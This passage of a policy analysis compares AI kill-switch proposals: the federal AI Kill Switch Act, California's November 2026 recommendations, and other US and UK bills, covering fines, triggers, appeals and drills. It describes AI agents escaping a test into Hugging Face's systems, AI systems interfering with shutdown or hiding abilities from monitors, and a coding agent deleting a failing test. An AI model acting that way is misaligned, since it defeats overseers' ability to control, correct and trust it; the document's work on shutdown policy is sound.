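The larger fine would severely hurt the smallest companies the bill covers. A firm with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and the maximum fine would be 15% of that. If a shutdown stopped half its sales, paying the fine would cost less than obeying, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order.

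The fines also apply only when a company stops too little, so a company that is unsure how much of its service an order covers has a legal reason to stop more than necessary. The risk of losing customers discourages this, and may often be enough to prevent it. Still, the department could make excessive shutdowns less likely by stating exactly which accounts or versions an order covers and accepting a company's honest attempt to stop only those.

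The bill does not provide for drills. The department must publish standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days, but these are voluntary and may arrive 90 days after the compulsory rules. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a test, but there is no exception for emergencies, so a company whose switch failed when it was needed might escape a fine by repairing it within 30 days. Regular drills would make companies much less likely to discover a defect during an emergency.

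### Which emergencies the federal bill would reach

A covered incident can be any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

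Only the second requires any harm, so the Secretary could act early, when an AI has few copies and a shutdown can do the most good. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. It could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because the agent may be pursuing an unintended goal. Officials could have thousands of such incidents to choose from, and little beyond the word "proportionate" would stop them from overreacting to a trivial one.

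The bill's limits could exclude much more serious cases. Lieu's office said the bill addressed both the attack on Hugging Face and the problems with Anthropic's models in June. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, since the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the main model in the attack was unreleased.

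Fable was available to customers in June, but the government was concerned about a way around its safeguards, so the Secretary would have had to stretch the bill's definition of loss of control to issue an order. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill would leave that law in place, so a future government might use it again with equally broad results.

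The bill is also unclear about new models. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If this phrase refers to a particular model, one released last week would have no income from the previous year and would fall outside the bill when few people depend on it and a shutdown would do the least harm. If it refers to the company's AI products in general, most leading developers would qualify. The department updates these definitions every year and could settle the question.

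### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the incidents of 2026. In an executive order of 18 September, he asked two agencies, one of them responsible for emergency services, for recommendations by 16 November, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order covered ways to require a kill switch, outside evaluation of AI systems and a broader duty to report loss-of-control incidents.

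The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals. Companies would have to develop plans for shutting down their models, and those plans would have to be verified. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

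According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. Letting the developer act first should limit the damage, because it can suspend an account or withdraw one version. But a developer may be willing to contain a system and still fail, as OpenAI did with the version it overlooked, and a power that applied only after a refusal would not help in that case.

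The announced recommendations have no equivalent of SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure, and they do not mention graded orders, notice to customers or an appeal. Legislators could add all of these when they write a bill. They have particular reason to consider the effects outside California, because so many AI companies are based there. An order from Sacramento could stop a model that a hospital in Ohio relies on, even though Ohio officials would have had no say in it.

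California's proposals would require more preparation than the federal bill. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, which is close to a compulsory drill. The quality of the demonstration would depend on who judged it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The report suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies.

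It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days. If one escaped copy doubled every day, there would be four copies after 48 hours and about 33,000 after 15 days. Early reports can limit collateral damage because officials who learn of an agent while it is in one place don't need a broad shutdown. Even 48 hours is far longer than the agents needed to get deep into Hugging Face's systems.

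### Other proposals in Washington and London

Two more bills in the US House of Representatives would give the federal government some power to stop dangerous models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for company risk managers, describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act that Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released on 19 November 2026. The outline includes civil penalties and "targeted" emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. "Targeted" suggests a selective shutdown, but how much the word matters depends on whether the final text requires officials to choose the narrowest measure that would work.

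The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, matters to shutdowns partly because it could limit what California may do. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws offering more protection. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that both this bill and the SAFE AI Act would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

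*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a similar power. The bill would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws. Blocking a model before its release avoids nearly all the harm that a later shutdown would do to those who depend on it, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But a block on release would not stop an agent that escaped while the developer was still testing the model, as OpenAI's did.

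*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The title refers to systems created in the United States, which is a fair point, since Britain could close every data centre on its territory without stopping a model that runs in Virginia. British companies would lose their computing services, and the shutdown might not stop any copies of the model. But a national power would still be useful against copies inside Britain, particularly if it could be used on a single data-centre hall or customer. Its limited reach is therefore a better argument for cooperating with other countries than for having no power at all.

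### The main proposals compared

The table covers the vetoed California bill, the federal bill and the recommendations that California announced in November.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | California, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown | The developer decides; the state would have to go to court | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
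| Graded measures | None; full shutdown only | Account suspension is compulsory; the department must consider throttling and fallback | Not announced |
| Critical infrastructure | Developer must take disruption into account | Department must consider it in rulemaking; no such duty for emergency orders | Not announced |
| Notice to users | None | After the order, where practicable | Not announced |
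| Appeal | Ordinary court proceedings | To the Secretary within 48 hours, without pausing the order; to a court within 60 days | Not announced |
| Drills | Yearly outside audit | None | Developers must demonstrate that they can shut down |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Not announced |
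| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In a House committee | Recommendations; no law yet |

The federal bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't, he will be in a good position to revive the bill, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber. In California, legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

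### Objections and the sponsors' replies

One objection to the federal bill is that an order takes effect before a judge reviews it. The sponsors want speed and a clear line of authority, and slow courts are one reason cutting power to a data centre would be so hard. Congress could still let orders take effect immediately but limit how long they last without a judge's approval. The Secretary could suspend an account for some weeks on the department's own authority, but would need a judge's approval within two or three days to keep a widely used model switched off. Judges would then spend their time on the orders that do the most damage.

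Businesses also worry about a sudden loss of service, as TechRepublic warned when the sponsors introduced the bill. Lieu has mostly answered a different complaint, that the bill would hold back innovation. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he compares the bill to crash-testing cars and says it does not slow companies' model development. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

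Customers might trust an AI more if they knew its maker could stop it. But a braking car usually does little harm to anyone else, whereas stopping a model may interrupt thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong. The provision on backup systems addresses those businesses' concern much better than either comparison does, and would do so more convincingly if it were compulsory. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is strong support for having a switch, but it doesn't show how much disruption voters would accept if the switch were used.

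Lieu concedes that the bill would not affect open-weight models. He calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change them as they like after release, and he has left open whether to include them in an alert system later. But the bill's text does not explicitly exempt them, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from offering an expensive open-weight model as a service might fall under it. An order to that company could stop only the copies on its own servers.

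Colgan and colleagues complain more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is only partly fair to the federal bill, which requires companies to maintain specific controls and the department to check that an order worked. But the companies' duties fall only on large AI companies, not on the data-centre operators, network providers or utilities that would have to act if a company's own controls failed.

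That keeps the bill from causing some kinds of collateral damage, since it gives no one a new power to black out a town or disconnect a region from the internet. But it also leaves a gap, as the Brown illustration shows. The developer is probably large enough for the bill to cover, but it cannot switch off the agent. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns too little to qualify. The co-location operator could isolate the firm's racks without disturbing the other tenants, but the bill would not let the Secretary order it to do so, because it does not offer the AI to anyone.
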